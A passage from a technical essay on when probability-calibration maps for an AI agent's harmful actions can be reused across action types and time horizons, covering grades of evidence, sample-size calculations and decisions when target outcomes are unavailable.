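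Errors within groups were sometimes larger. Among people aged 18 to 24, the true death rate in the target was 2.2%. The multicalibrated model was off by 1.8 percentage points, while the unadjusted source rate for that age group was off by 1.6. In a second experiment, on voting, a version that used decision trees to find errors performed badly when the shift followed a logistic formula. The guarantee depends on choosing a collection of weights that includes the real shift or a close approximation of it.

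*HappyMap* (2023) extends these results from averages to predictions and uncertainty estimates for unseen targets. *Multi-CATE* (2024) uses the approach to make estimates of an action's effect robust to unknown covariate shifts. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) adds a theorem on when multicalibration itself carries over from source to target. All of this work assumes covariate shift, so it can help when an agent takes a familiar action in a new mix of cases, but it doesn't justify applying a one-day map at 30 days.

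### Grades of evidence

Evidence for reusing a map can be graded from weakest to strongest:

1. **A causal argument.** The operator explains why each score should mean the same in both strata. For example, overwriting and deleting a file may cause lasting harm only through a missing backup, and the score may depend on whether a backup exists. The argument identifies what to measure, but it can be wrong about other causes of harm.
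2. **Checks of overlap.** The operator compares the features and scores of the two strata, without needing target outcomes. These checks can rule out an assumption. In the earlier example, 60% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones scored above the cutoff. If 70% of target actions scored above it, no base rate could explain this and label shift would be false. A share between 10% and 60% would be consistent with label shift but would not confirm it.
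3. **Success on held-out horizons or actions.** The operator fits the map without one action, tests it on that action, and repeats this for the others. The same can be done with horizons. This directly tests the ability to transfer, but on strata other than the target.
4. **Outcomes from the target stratum.** The operator collects independent outcomes there and tests the corrected probabilities against a margin fixed in advance.

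In the third grade, the number of held-out strata matters as well as the number of cases. If a map succeeds on all of ten held-out actions, and the new action is like a random draw from the same population, the exact 95% upper bound on the map's chance of failing on the new action is still 26%. Lowering this bound to 5% would take 59 successes with no failures. New actions often differ from the old ones, which makes even that bound less reliable.

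The best test of whether a map can be reused across horizons is to hold out the longest one. A map fitted at one and 30 days may work well at 14 days, but that is little evidence that it will work at 90. The operator should report the largest error at any held-out horizon as well as the average, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* does.

### Testing against a margin

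The margin in the fourth grade is the largest error acceptable for the decision. The operator must set it before the test, because after seeing a 3-point error they may be tempted to call 4 points acceptable. The map passes if the whole confidence interval for its bias lies within the margin.

At an event rate of 10%, the number of independent outcomes for a 95% interval of ±2 points is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 865.$$

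With a margin of 3 points, an observed bias of 0.5 points would then pass, because the interval runs from −1.5 to 2.5, but a bias of 1.5 points would fail. If the margin is 2 points, 865 outcomes are too few, because the map would pass only if its observed bias were almost exactly zero. About 2,400 outcomes would give a perfectly calibrated map an 80% chance of passing.

These numbers are for the average bias in one stratum. Checking ten score ranges separately, with the same precision in each, would take about 8,650 outcomes in total, and more if the bounds had to hold simultaneously. Rarer events also need more data because they need narrower intervals. At an event rate of 1%, an interval of ±2 points is too wide to be useful, and one of ±0.2 points takes about 9,500 outcomes.

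At a 30-day horizon, a single system has about 12 separate windows a year, so it would take 72 years to supply 865 outcomes. A hundred systems could supply them in about nine months, provided that a shared fault doesn't make many of them fail together.

### When target outcomes cannot be had

For irreversible actions and long horizons, the operator may never observe this many outcomes. The operator can then work out a range of probabilities consistent with what is known and see whether the decision changes within it. In the example of the 1,000 actions, a check cost 20 units and prevented a loss of 100, so it was worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeded 20%. With that cost and loss, the check is worthwhile whether the 30-day probability is 35% or 45%.

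The range of 1% to 51% for deleting files without overlap is too wide to settle whether to check. On average, checking loses 19 units more than skipping the check if the probability is 1%, and 31 units less if it is 51%. An operator with no reason to favour either end of the range can limit the largest possible regret to 19 units by checking.

The operator can also change the action so that existing data apply. Backing up data before deleting it may move the deletion into a class of reversible actions with a long record of outcomes. If an action can still be stopped after a day, the operator can approve it one day at a time, making a new one-day forecast each morning. These forecasts must be calibrated on later days as well as the first, and each day's outcomes can be used to check this.

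Simulated tests can supply outcomes that would be too dangerous to collect in reality. However, Lu notes that applying a result from synthetic data to real data requires assumptions that the synthetic data cannot supply. A map fitted in simulation comes from another stratum, so reusing it requires the same evidence as reusing any other map taken from a different stratum. An operator can test the simulator on reversible actions, for which real outcomes exist, before relying on it for irreversible ones.

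If none of these options is available, the operator should report the stratum as untested and give the range instead of a single corrected probability. The agent can then decline such actions or pass them to a person, who should see the range and the assumption behind each end.
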